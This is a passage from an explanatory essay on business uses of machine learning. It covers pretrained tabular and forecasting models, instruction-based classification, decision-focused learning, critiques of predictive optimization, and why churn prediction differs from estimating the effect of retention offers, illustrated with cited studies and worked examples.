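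The advantage of pretraining shrinks as the number of labels grows. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on clinical data. On a small diabetes table, TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 and XGBoost 0.828, a difference within the margin of error. On two large intensive-care databases, XGBoost was clearly ahead, with 0.819 to 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other. *Beyond IID* (2026) includes a time-ordered table of 1.25 million rows, on which all three boosted-tree programs had an error of 0.157. The pretrained model TabICLv2 had an error of 0.167, worse than a plain linear model's 0.163.

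Later versions have caught up on some of this. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the best earlier pretrained models fell behind tuned conventional ones on large or time-ordered tables, and that the new version leads both TabArena and a broader benchmark, BeyondArena. A firm with a few thousand rows should probably try a pretrained model first, while one with a million rows should test both pretrained and conventional models.

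Time series, such as a shop's daily sales, need no hand labelling, because each day's sales are the label for the forecast made the day before. But there may be too little history, and a new product has none. Pretrained forecasting models such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, which were trained on large collections of series from many fields, can forecast a new series from its recent values without training on the shop's data. A sensible check is whether their forecasts are more accurate than repeating last week's sales.

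### Classifying from a written instruction

A firm classifying text may need no labelled examples. It can ask a language model "Is this message a complaint, a question or an order?" and use the answer. Typed decision models, which are built for this purpose, take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option.

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the models in 24 published language-processing papers with Jev, a typed decision model from TypeSafe, and kept each paper's label definitions, test data and measures. With no labelled examples, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. These included all 8 where the published method had not trained on the task's labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had. The researchers deliberately included many tasks that looked hard, so Jev's success rate could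 be higher on ordinary business tasks.

They attributed 18 of the 34 shortfalls to conventions that the human labellers followed but that aren't clear from the labels' names. In one hate-speech data set, for example, the label "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Jev interpreted the label literally and applied it to 85 posts, while the human labellers had applied it to 150. Unstated conventions may matter less than the 18 of 34 figure suggests, because adding sentences that spelled them out raised scores by 2.5 points on average, compared with 14.4 points for fully rewriting the questions using labelled data.

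Earlier comparisons show a similar pattern. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that language models given only an instruction matched or beat a trained classifier at judging sentiment, but mostly did worse at sorting texts by genre and topic, where the categories follow specific guidelines. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), which sorts reports of attacks by type, an instructed model scored 0.95 on bombings and the best trained model scored 0.96. No instruction conveyed what the human coders meant by the category "Unknown", and the instructed models scored below 0.1 on it, while the best trained model scored 0.65.

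In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) used five tasks to measure how many labels a fine-tuned model needs to beat Jev working from an instruction. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on the task's own labels. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a fairly small text classifier, and Qwen3.5-4B, a larger language model.

| Task | Classes | Labels DeBERTa needed to overtake Jev | Labels Qwen3.5-4B needed |
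|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Sentiment of financial news | 3 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Type of question | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests to a home assistant | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests to a general assistant | 150 | Never clearly, with 14,939 | 500–2,500, narrowly |

The number of classes explains part of the difference. With 100 labels for 150 classes, at least 50 classes have no example, and DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev. But the hate-speech result has more to do with how strictly the labellers defined hate speech. Jev and two similar models put about half of the probability on hate speech, although the human labellers had applied that label to only 31% of the posts. About 100 labels were enough to teach a trained model a stricter standard. The other tasks were also easier than in practice, since each text came with at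 most 22 options.

Instructions work on tables too, though less well. In *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026), averaged over 32 tables, language models that saw no labelled rows scored a positive case above a negative one about 71% of the time at best. TabPFN-3 Plus reached 75% with 16 labelled rows. If a firm already has a few dozen labelled rows, it should use them.

### Language models as supervised learning

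Ng argues that even when a language model can do a task without labels, the model itself is a product of supervised learning. In the sentence "The customer paid the invoice late", for example, the input could be "The customer paid the" and the label "invoice". A large collection of text supplies trillions of such examples, and nobody has to label them by hand. The usual loss is the logistic loss, extended from two outcomes to many thousands of possible next words.

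That accurately describes the first and largest stage of training, but developers then add reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole answer and receives a score, for instance for whether its code passes a set of tests. The score measures how good the answer was but doesn't supply the right one. Because the model writes the answers, its own behaviour also determines which examples it trains on. In both respects this is closer to Ng's helicopter than to his spam filter. Some supervised learning remains, because the score often comes from another model that developers trained on people's judgments of which of two answers is better.

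Ng is right about where most of a language model's knowledge comes from, but his point doesn't cover everything that makes the model useful. It also doesn't show that the firm's own task is supervised learning, because the labels used to train the model were next words, and the firm never had to collect any examples of complaints.

### Forecasting with no training set

Questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter are a harder test because each comes up only once, so there is no table of past cases with the same features to train on. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments on such questions for AI systems and compares their forecasts with those of professional human forecasters.

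Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. This gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although that does not prove the two sides are equal. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a different benchmark, comparing models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests.

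A general model can now forecast about as well as skilled people on questions that have no labelled examples, so the claim that commercial prediction reduces to supervised learning is incomplete.

### Why checking still takes labels

Metaculus could find out how accurate the forecasts were only by waiting for the events to happen and scoring the forecasts. A firm that classifies messages by giving a model an instruction also needs to check its accuracy. Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether an instruction would be enough, so the firm has to label some messages by hand and compare them with the model's answers. If the model gets 90% of 400 randomly chosen messages right, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way.

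Jev's own confidence is not a substitute for labelled examples. Iqbal and colleagues set a threshold at which Jev would answer roughly the 80% of cases it was most confident about and leave the rest to people. It got 20.5% of the answered cases wrong on financial news and 42.4% on hate speech. The trained DeBERTa, with the same kind of threshold, got 7.9% and 22.4% wrong. Labels can make Jev's confidence more reliable. On hate speech, with the mix of classes altered, the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy was 27 points. A correction that used no labels reduced the gap to 25 points, and one that used labels reduced it to 7.

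The test labels should also be new or private. A language model may have read a public data set and its answers during training, which is another form of leakage. *Do You Even Need More Data?* therefore includes eight tables published after October 2024, too late for any of the models to have trained on them. Scores on these tables were 0.05 to 0.08 lower, but TabPFN-3 Plus dropped by a similar amount, which suggests the new tables were simply harder.

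Testing a system on rare events still requires checking many examples. A company that detects fraud with a written instruction does not need the 80 training frauds. But to know its detection rate to within 5 percentage points, it needs about 246 payments known to be fraudulent. At a fraud rate of 0.1%, it would have to check about 246,000 randomly chosen payments to find them.

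## From a prediction to a decision

Suppose the company with the invoices has an accurate model that predicts a customer will pay a $40,000 invoice late. The company could arrange an overdraft so that it can still pay its staff that month, or it could phone the customer. The overdraft is worth having if the prediction is right, but the phone call is worth making only if phoning gets customers to pay sooner. The company can't learn that from an accurate prediction of lateness.

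### The umbrella and the rain dance

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with two decisions about rain. One person sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. Another faces a drought and must decide whether to invest in a rain dance. The first only needs to know how likely rain is, because an umbrella has no effect on the weather. The second needs to know whether dancing causes rain, and could not learn that even from a perfect forecast.

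They express this as a formula. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the action changes the payoff by:

$$\frac{d\pi(X_0, Y)}{dX_0} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}}_{\text{causation}}$$

The prediction term is what the action is worth if the outcome stays as it is. An umbrella is useful in the rain and a nuisance in the sun, so its owner has to predict Y, whether it will rain. The causation term is how much the action changes the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome matters. It is zero for the umbrella because carrying one does not affect the weather (∂Y/∂X₀ = 0). For the rain dance, the prediction term is zero because dancing is useful only if it brings rain. A real dance might cost money,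 but the cost would be the same in any weather, so calculating it would not require a forecast.

The overdraft is like an umbrella because it has no effect on when the customer pays. If it costs $100 to arrange and missing a payday would cost the company $2,000, the overdraft is worth $1,900 when the customer pays late and wastes $100 otherwise. The phone call is much closer to a rain dance. It uses $5 of staff time whether or not the customer was going to be late, so the prediction term is −$5 for every invoice, and any gain has to come from the causation term. Estimating that term requires different data, usually from an experiment.

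An umbrella decision depends only on the predicted value, so the weights inside the model don't have to mean anything. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a regression that estimates a weight of 1 ± 0.001 on one feature and 4 ± 10 on another. Someone who wanted to know the second feature's effect would have to report the 4 with its uncertainty, but someone who only wanted good predictions would shrink it towards zero, because most of it is probably noise. Many machine learning methods do this automatically by penalising large weights, using held-out data to decide how strong the penalty should be.

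### A study of joint replacements

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that umbrella problems are common, and give hiring teachers, targeting health inspections and lending as examples. Their main evidence comes from hip and knee replacements, which about 500,000 people a year receive through Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people. The surgery costs roughly $15,000 and is painful, and many patients are still significantly disabled months later. A patient who dies soon afterwards has gone through the surgery and recovery for little benefit. The researchers counted a surgery as futile if the patient died between one and twelve months after it. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them, which would have brought back the causation term.

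They started with 7.4 million Medicare patients, of whom 98,090 had a joint replacement in 2010. From insurance claims filed before the surgery, they built 3,305 variables describing each patient's age, illnesses and use of health care. They trained a regression on 65,395 of the patients and tested it on the other 32,695. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in the eleven-month window, roughly the normal annual death rate for people on Medicare, so the average surgery was not futile. But the model could pick out groups with a much higher risk. Of the 10% of test patients with the highest predicted risk, 24.2% died in the window, and of the riskiest 1%, 43.5% did. (The paper's text puts this last figure at 56%, but its table has 43.5%, which fits better with its statement that this group accounts for a tenth of all futile surgeries.)

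The researchers then simulated reallocating surgeries from the riskiest 10% of recipients to other eligible patients who had not had a replacement and had at least a median risk of dying. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile surgeries and redirect $158 million a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

Some of the simulation's assumptions are doubtful. The researchers acknowledge that some of the replacements followed fractures or other emergencies, and doctors could not have postponed those. If fracture patients are frailer than average, the riskiest group probably contains many of them, and the estimated savings are too high. The simulation also assumes that everyone who survives the year benefits equally. The researchers support this by showing that physical therapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain did not vary significantly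 with predicted risk. But these measures indicate how bad the joint was before surgery, not how much the surgery helped. In a detailed critique of the study, *Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang and colleagues, points out that a patient can survive the year with severe complications, and that patients differ in how quickly they recover and how much risk they will accept.

They also calculate that about four people would be refused surgery for each futile one averted, which they describe as getting 80% of the decisions wrong. For the riskiest 1% alone, the same table implies about 1.5 people refused per futile surgery averted, and they concede that their objection is weaker if the proposal covers only that group. Their count leaves out the patients who would get the surgeries instead. In the simulation, the total number of operations stays the same, and 10,512 more of them go to people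 who live long enough to benefit. Someone still has to decide whether a one-in-four risk of death is a good enough reason to make a patient wait. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the model's accuracy doesn't measure.

### Turning a risk into a yes or no

Businesses can often put a price on each kind of mistake. Suppose a lender earns $200 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses $1,800 if not. If q is the probability of default, the expected profit is:

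$$200(1-q) - 1800q \;=\; 200 - 2000q$$

This is positive when q is below 10%, so the lender should approve every applicant below that threshold and turn down the rest. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. A lender that approved everyone more likely than not to repay would lend to people with a 40% risk of default and lose an average of $600 on each.

Accuracy can be misleading here. Suppose half the applicants have a 2% risk of default and the other half have an 18% risk. A model that labels everyone "will repay" is right 90% of the time, and a lender that follows it breaks even. A model that labels the safer half "will repay" and the riskier half "will default" is right only 58% of the time, because most of the riskier half would have repaid. But a lender that follows it earns $160 on each loan it makes, or $80 per applicant.

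As with ad clicks, the predicted probabilities have to be accurate. If the model predicts an 8% default risk for a group of applicants whose true risk is 12%, the lender expects to earn $40 per loan but loses $40 on average. Lending also counts as an umbrella problem only if the loan terms are fixed. Wang and colleagues note that charging a higher premium based on a risk prediction can make the borrower less likely to repay, which brings back the causation term.

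### How much to stock

Some decisions are about an amount. A shop has to order its stock before it knows how much customers will want. Say it loses $6 for each sale it misses and $2 for each item left unsold. If Q is the order and D the demand, its cost is:

$$C(Q) \;=\; 2\max(Q-D,\,0) \;+\; 6\max(D-Q,\,0)$$

To find the best order, consider adding one more item. If demand turns out to be high enough, the item sells and saves the shop $6. Otherwise it costs $2. The shop should keep adding items until these balance, which happens when there is a 75% chance that demand will be no higher than the order:

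$$P(D \le Q) \;=\; \frac{6}{6+2} \;=\; 0.75$$

So the shop should stock to the 75th percentile of demand. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem.

Ordering the average demand would cost the shop more than necessary, even if its forecast of that average were perfect. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 60, 80, 100, 120 or 140. The average is 100, and ordering 100 costs the shop an average of $96 a day, a third more than the $72 it would pay if it ordered 120.

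The shop can easily fix this within supervised learning by changing the loss. A model trained with the squared loss predicts the average, while one trained with the cost formula above predicts the 75th percentile. The features, labels and training method can stay the same.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) judges forecasting models by their inventory cost in a simulation, both for single shops and for a warehouse that supplies several. However, the simulated shop orders exactly the forecast amount, so if missed sales cost more than leftover stock, a model that correctly forecasts average demand would usually look worse than one that forecasts too high.

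For other decisions, the average is enough. The expected time for a route is the sum of the expected times on its roads, so a delivery firm can plug in the average for each road. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on these methods, explains that the average is enough when the cost is proportional to the unknown quantity and the available choices don't depend on it. The newsvendor's cost changes slope where demand equals the amount ordered, so the newsvendor needs a percentile of demand instead. With several products, one number per product may not be enough to find the best order, and the firm then needs the whole distribution of demand.

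### When a more accurate model makes worse decisions

Even where the average is the right thing to predict, the model with the smaller error can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a courier can choose between road A, which always takes 30 minutes, and road B, which will take 28 minutes today. One model predicts 31 minutes for road B, an error of 3, so the courier takes road A and arrives two minutes later than necessary. Another model predicts 10 minutes, an error of 18, so the courier takes road B, the faster road.

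Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, propose measuring a model's error by what its decisions cost. Let c be the true costs, such as the times on each road, ĉ the predicted ones, and w*(c) the best decision if the costs are c. The loss is:

$$\ell(\hat c, c) \;=\; c^\top w^*(\hat c) \;-\; c^\top w^*(c)$$

This is the true cost of the decision that the prediction leads to, minus the true cost of the best decision. For the courier, it is 2 when the prediction is 31 minutes and 0 when the prediction is 10 minutes.

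A perfect prediction always has zero loss, so the choice of loss matters only when the model can't predict perfectly. In an example from Liu's tutorial, the cost of one route is fixed at 1 and the cost of the other varies along a curve with a single feature, such as the weather. A straight line can't match the whole curve. The line with the smallest squared error crosses 1 when the feature is about 4, but the true curve crosses 1 when the feature is about 1, so drivers who relied on the line would take the wrong route whenever the feature was between 1 and 4. Another line fits the data much worse overall but crosses 1 in the right place, and leads to nearly perfect decisions.

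The example also helps show which labels to collect. Extra observations where the varying route is obviously better or worse improve the fit but change no decisions. Observations near the crossing point are much more useful. Similarly, for a lender with a 10% risk threshold, data on applicants with a risk of around 10% is more useful than data on those at 1% or 40%.

Training directly on the decision loss is difficult because training usually works by making small changes that reduce the loss, and a small change in a prediction often leaves the decision the same. If the prediction for road B changes from 31 minutes to 30.5, the courier still takes road A, and the loss stays at 2. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore use a substitute, SPO+, that is never smaller than the decision loss and has no flat stretches where the decision is wrong. For the courier, SPO+ is 4 when the prediction for road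 B is 31 minutes, 2 when it is 30, and 0 when it is 29 or less, so training can reduce it in small steps.

### Whether training on decisions pays

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ with linear models on simulated route-finding across a grid of 40 roads. When the true relation between features and travel times was linear or nearly linear, ordinary least squares did about as well as SPO+, and slightly better when the data were noisy. SPO+ did better than least squares as the true relation became more curved. But with 5,000 examples, random forests (a flexible method that averages many decision trees) did about as well as SPO+ without using route information.

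*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that if the set of candidate models includes the true one and there are enough data, fitting the model first and optimising afterwards gives better decisions than training on the decision loss. If the set does not include the true model, the result reverses. Liu's explanation is that the decision loss discards much of the information in the data. This helps when no candidate model can be right everywhere, because the fit is concentrated on what matters for the decision, but it slows learning when one could be.

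Experiments with neural networks mostly favour training for decision quality. In *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018), which covers budget allocation, matching and recommendation, the conventionally trained networks were more accurate in almost all cases but produced worse decisions. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) found the same for a health programme deciding which expectant and new mothers to phone, with the biggest gains when data were scarce. But the researchers estimated these gains from simulations and reweighted past records, not from a live programme.

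The best field evidence comes from Sierra Leone, where the government used a decision-aware model to allocate free medicines for women and young children. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a pilot in five randomly selected districts raised consumption of the medicines by 19%. The government then extended the system nationwide. It covers an estimated two million people, and its server costs $30 a month. The pilot compared districts with and without the system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on decisions and how much an ordinary forecast with a sensible allocation rule would have achieved.

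In retail, keeping prediction and decision separate can still work well. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes the winning entry in the VN2 inventory competition, which forecast demand and then applied a separate ordering rule that took costs into account. According to the report, better accuracy does not necessarily lower inventory costs, especially when sales are sporadic or the shop has run out of stock. It seems sensible for a company to start with a flexible model and an ordering rule based on its real costs, and to try decision-focused training if the model is still clearly wrong near the points where decisions change.

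### The case against decisions based on predictive accuracy

All of these methods assume that the company knows its costs and that its actions don't change the outcome. Wang and colleagues doubt that these assumptions often hold. They say they found no problem in their analysis where a decision-maker could find the best action without a causal model, and they think few real problems resemble the umbrella example.

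"Against Predictive Optimization" defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about those people based on the predictions. The definition covers lending and hiring but not stocking a shop. It also excludes automated essay grading, which imitates past human judgments instead of predicting the future. The paper argues that predictive optimization systems fail "on their own terms", meaning that they do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers promise.

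To test this, they went through 387 news reports, academic papers, machine learning competitions and other documents, and found 47 potential examples. They chose eight for close study because the decisions were serious and the systems widely used. Four of the eight are commercial products for lending, hiring, life insurance and health-risk scoring. The health-risk product is the algorithm that used medical costs as a proxy for need. According to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a plain-language account of the project, the team also read over 100 papers on the shortcomings of such systems to select seven criticisms. Four of these overlap with the seven conditions: predictions that do not determine what action to take, proxy labels, distribution shift and limits to prediction. The others are unequal performance between groups, the lack of any practical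 way to contest a decision, and people gaming the system.

The team then checked every criticism against every system, 56 combinations in all, and found at least partial evidence for each one. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, all seven criticisms rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, as do six of the seven for Upstart, a lending system. Such evidence can be a study of a similar system or the team's own argument. Wang and colleagues attribute the gaps to companies' secrecy and a shortage of published research. That explanation is fair, but the evidence against the commercial systems is still weaker than the evidence against well-studied public ones, such as the COMPAS risk scores that American courts use.

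They also accept that private companies have more latitude than governments. A travel agency that predicts who may want a holiday and sends them offers meets their definition, but they find the practice much less objectionable because little is at stake. All four later co-wrote the more moderate paper by Liu and colleagues.

Their test doesn't show whether a flawed system is better than what it replaces. They discuss alternatives, including simple published categories and partial lotteries, but don't measure how well these would perform.

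### Algorithms that pay for themselves

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) make that comparison in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*. Ludwig and Mullainathan also wrote the umbrella paper. They divide a policy's benefit to the public by its net cost to the government, which is the upfront cost minus any savings. If the savings exceed the upfront cost, the policy pays for itself, and the ratio is infinite by convention. All four algorithms they examine have an infinite ratio.

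| Decision | What the algorithm improves on | Estimated gain | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to release before trial in New York City | Judges' decisions | $34.5 million a year in jail costs, for about $4 million to build | Simulation, with some figures from a tool now in use |
| Which workplaces to inspect for safety | A count of past injuries | 15,934 fewer serious injuries, worth $844 million to workers | Estimate from past data |
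| Which emergency patients to test for a heart attack | Doctors' judgment | About $4.8 billion a year in Medicare costs | Simulation from past data |
| Which college students need remedial courses | A placement test | $230 per student in public subsidies, for $140 per student | Randomised trial |

The course-placement result is the most convincing because it comes from a randomised trial at seven colleges. The algorithm used broader information about each student's academic background than the placement test did. It raised the share of students placed directly into college-level courses by 2.6 percentage points in maths and 13.6 in English, and the pass rate did not fall. Students also saved an average of $150.

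The other estimates depend on whether people would follow the algorithm, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how many emergency doctors would. But the possible savings are so large compared with the cost of the software that even a modest effect could pay for it. The researchers say the gains can be this big because officials often rank cases badly, so a better ranking helps without extra spending, and because software costs little to run on more cases.

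The inspection estimate is relevant to the dispute over causation. Choosing workplaces by their predicted number of injuries would avert 15,934 serious injuries, while choosing them by the estimated effect of an inspection would avert 16,524, only about 4% more. The workplaces with the highest predicted injuries were therefore nearly the same as the ones where inspectors could do the most good. This isn't guaranteed to hold elsewhere, and it may well not hold for customers about to cancel a subscription.

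Neither paper can show how often such systems work, because both used selected cases. Wang and colleagues drew their criticisms from past controversies, while Ludwig and colleagues looked for carefully built algorithms and do not claim that algorithms are better than other policies on average. Ludwig also runs the research centre that built New York's release tool. Ludwig and colleagues recommend more development and trials rather than immediate wide use, and Wang and colleagues want developers to justify their systems before deployment. A company could meet both demands by running a randomised trial of its algorithm against its existing method, as the seven colleges did.

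## Predicting an outcome versus predicting the effect of an action

A mobile phone company can use records of which past customers left to train a model that predicts who will leave next (marketers call the loss of customers churn). It can then send a discount to the customers with the highest predicted risk. Many firms choose whom to target this way. But the discount is worth sending only if it changes what the customer does, and the model doesn't predict whether it will.

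### Two outcomes, one record

Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. Each customer has two, Y(1) with the discount and Y(0) without it. Each equals 1 if the customer would stay and 0 if the customer would leave. The treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 for a customer who stays only because of the discount, 0 for one who would do the same thing either way, and −1 for one whom the discount drives away.

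The company sees what a customer does with the discount or without it, but never both. If it sends a customer the discount and she stays, her treatment effect is 1 if she would otherwise have left and 0 if she would have stayed anyway, and her record looks the same in both cases. Withholding the discount next year wouldn't show which is true, because by then she may have a new job or a rival may have cut its prices. Late-payment labels arrive slowly and fraud labels are rare, but a company can get more of them by waiting or by paying people to check. It can never observe a single customer's treatment effect, so the training data has no label for it.

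It can estimate an average over many similar customers, though. For customers with features x, the average treatment effect is:

$$\tau(x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\big]$$

Suppose the company tosses a coin for each customer to decide who gets the discount. The customers who get it (T = 1) and those who don't (T = 0) are then alike on average in every other way, so the difference between their outcomes must come from the discount, apart from chance:

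$$\tau(x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1, X=x] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=0, X=x]$$

Both terms on the right are predictions of a recorded outcome, so supervised learning can estimate each of them. The experiment makes it possible to estimate the effect from these two predictions, even though the effect itself has no labels.

### The riskiest customers and the most responsive

Suppose the company can afford 100 offers and has two groups of 100 customers.

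| | Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer | Customers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Group B | 30 | 15 | 15 |

Even a perfect churn model would put group A first, because its customers are twice as likely to leave. But the offers would save only 2 customers in group A, compared with 15 in group B. If each offer costs $10 and a customer who stays is worth $200, the company would spend $1,000 on either group and gain $400 from group A or $3,000 from group B.

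This pattern is quite plausible. Many people in group A may already have signed with a rival or be moving abroad, so a small discount won't change their minds. Those in group B may just be comparing prices.

Even a very large experiment can't show how the offer affected each customer. The 2 customers saved in group A could be 2 people the offer persuaded to stay, or the net result of persuading 10 and driving away 8. The average effect is the same in both cases. If some feature separates the 10 from the 8, the company can find it by comparing smaller groups, but otherwise it has to treat them all alike.

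Companies also care more about profit than about the number of customers they keep. Lemmens and Gupta's *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* (2020) trains a model to rank customers by the profit an offer adds after its cost, and penalizes mistakes more heavily for customers with more money at stake. In two field experiments, campaigns based on this model were significantly more profitable than those based on competing models.

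### Why old records mislead

Firms usually have plenty of records of past actions, such as old prices and advertisements, but learning the effects of those actions from the records can give wrong answers. For example, a hotel with 100 rooms might charge $100 on ordinary nights and fill 60 rooms, but charge $200 during a festival and fill 95. A model that predicts rooms sold from the price will learn, correctly, that expensive nights are fuller. A travel website could use the model to guess how busy the hotel is.

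The hotel's manager can't use the model to set prices. Used that way, it would predict that charging $200 every night would fill 95 rooms and bring in $19,000. On an ordinary night that price might fill 20 rooms and bring in $4,000, less than the $6,000 the hotel makes now. The festival raised both the price and the demand, so high prices and full rooms appeared together in the data even though the high prices didn't fill the rooms. Statisticians call this confounding.

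Adding a feature for festivals doesn't solve the problem if the hotel always charges $200 during festivals and $100 the rest of the time, because the model has no data on ordinary nights at $200. Managers also set prices in response to things that nobody writes down, such as a call from a tour operator. A small experiment avoids both problems. The hotel could toss a coin before each ordinary night and charge $110 for heads and $100 for tails. If it fills an average of 57 rooms at $110 and 60 at $100, the higher price brings in $6,270 a night instead of $6,000.

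The error from confounding has an exact form. If a firm compares the people who received some treatment with those who did not, the gap splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=0] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid T=1]}_{\text{effect on those treated}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid T=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid T=0]}_{\text{difference without treatment}}$$

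Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people who click on a shop's search ad buy something, compared with 20 of every 1,000 who don't click, a gap of 80 purchases. If 95 of the 100 buyers would have bought without the ad, the ad caused 5 purchases. The other 75 arise because people who click are already more interested in the shop. This "difference without treatment" would be zero on average if a coin toss decided who got the ad.

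The online marketplace eBay ran large field experiments to measure the effect of its search ads. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report that the returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had estimated. Ads that appeared when people searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is already looking for the site and can click the ordinary link instead. Ads on other search terms attracted new and infrequent users, but most of the ad spending went on frequent users, whose purchases the ads did not influence, so the average return was negative.

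An accurate click model would give those frequent users high scores, even though eBay gained almost nothing from their clicks.

### Offers that made customers leave

A wireless company in South America had good reason to think that recommending larger plans would help it keep customers. Many were paying extra to top up monthly plans that were too small, and earlier research had linked such overspending to churn. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, selected 64,147 customers who would have saved money on one of the two largest plans. The company phoned a random 54,089 of them, recommended a larger plan, and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months. It did not contact the other 10,058.

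Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers the company had phoned switched to another provider, compared with 6.4% of those it had not phoned. The campaign therefore caused about 1,900 more customers to leave.

To judge the campaign fairly, an analyst has to compare everyone the company phoned with everyone it did not. Looking only at the 828 people who accepted the offer would make the campaign seem to work, because 5.9% of them left, compared with 6.4% of the control group. But these people chose to accept, and anyone already thinking of leaving had little reason to sign up for a larger plan. That comparison also leaves out the 53,261 people who turned the offer down, 10.1% of whom left.

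Ascarza and colleagues propose two explanations. The call may have overcome customers' inertia by showing them that switching was easy. Even customers who rejected the offer later changed plans within the company more often than the control group (8.2% against 6.5%), and this held after the researchers adjusted for differences between those who accept offers and those who reject them. The call may also have reminded customers how much they had been spending.

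The call raised churn by 4.6 percentage points among customers whose spending had been falling and by 2.4 points among those whose spending had been rising. Falling spending was also one of the signs that a customer was likely to leave, so if the company had used a churn model to decide whom to phone, it would probably have chosen the customers whose churn the call increased most.

Ascarza compared the two ways of choosing customers in a later paper, *Retention Futility* (2018). The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* describes the paper's two field trials. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a wireless company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza used each trial to model how customers with different histories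 responded to the offer.

Because the trials assigned the offers at random, a researcher can use their data to test different ways of choosing customers without running a new campaign for each. To evaluate a rule such as "send it to the riskiest third", the researcher compares churn among the customers in that third who got the offer with churn among those who didn't. Choosing customers by their predicted response instead of their risk reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, and sending the offer to the riskiest customers sometimes increased churn.

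Grewal points out in Ascarza's "Retention Futility" that these comparisons are simulations on the trial data. Neither company ran the two policies side by side. This is a fairly small weakness, since the simulations rest on random assignment and not on a model of how customers behave. A larger weakness is that both trials are about customer retention, where an offer can backfire.

### The case for predicting outcomes anyway

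Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that a firm need not always run an experiment and model the treatment effect, though these results seem to imply that it should. Experiments large enough to train a model on are expensive, because the firm must give offers to people who don't need them and withhold offers from people who would have responded. Some firms can't run them at all. A company with a few large business customers, for example, can hardly withhold a service from half of them. A firm also often needs much less than an accurate estimate of the effect.

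Suppose the phone company makes its offer to 1,000 customers like those in group A and not to another 1,000, and does the same for group B. If the results match the true rates, it will estimate an effect of 2 percentage points in group A, with a margin of error of 4.3, and 15 points in group B, with a margin of 3.6. It can't tell whether the offer has any effect on group A, but it can be confident that the offers should go to group B.

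Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that confounded records can sometimes be better than a clean experiment. Estimates can be wrong because of bias, which pushes them all in the same direction, or variance, which scatters them at random. Estimates from a small experiment are unbiased but vary a lot, while those from a large set of old records vary little but are biased by confounding.

Say an offer pays for itself if it raises a customer's chance of buying by at least 1 percentage point, and for some type of customer the true effect is 2 points. The firm should send the offer, and it makes a mistake if its estimate comes out below 1. With invented numbers, and assuming that the estimates follow a bell curve, the chance of a mistake is:

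| Source of the estimate | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Chance of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 2.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Records that understate the effect a little | 1.5 | 0.3 | 5% |
| Records that understate it a lot | 0.8 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Records that overstate it | 3.0 | 0.3 | Almost 0% |

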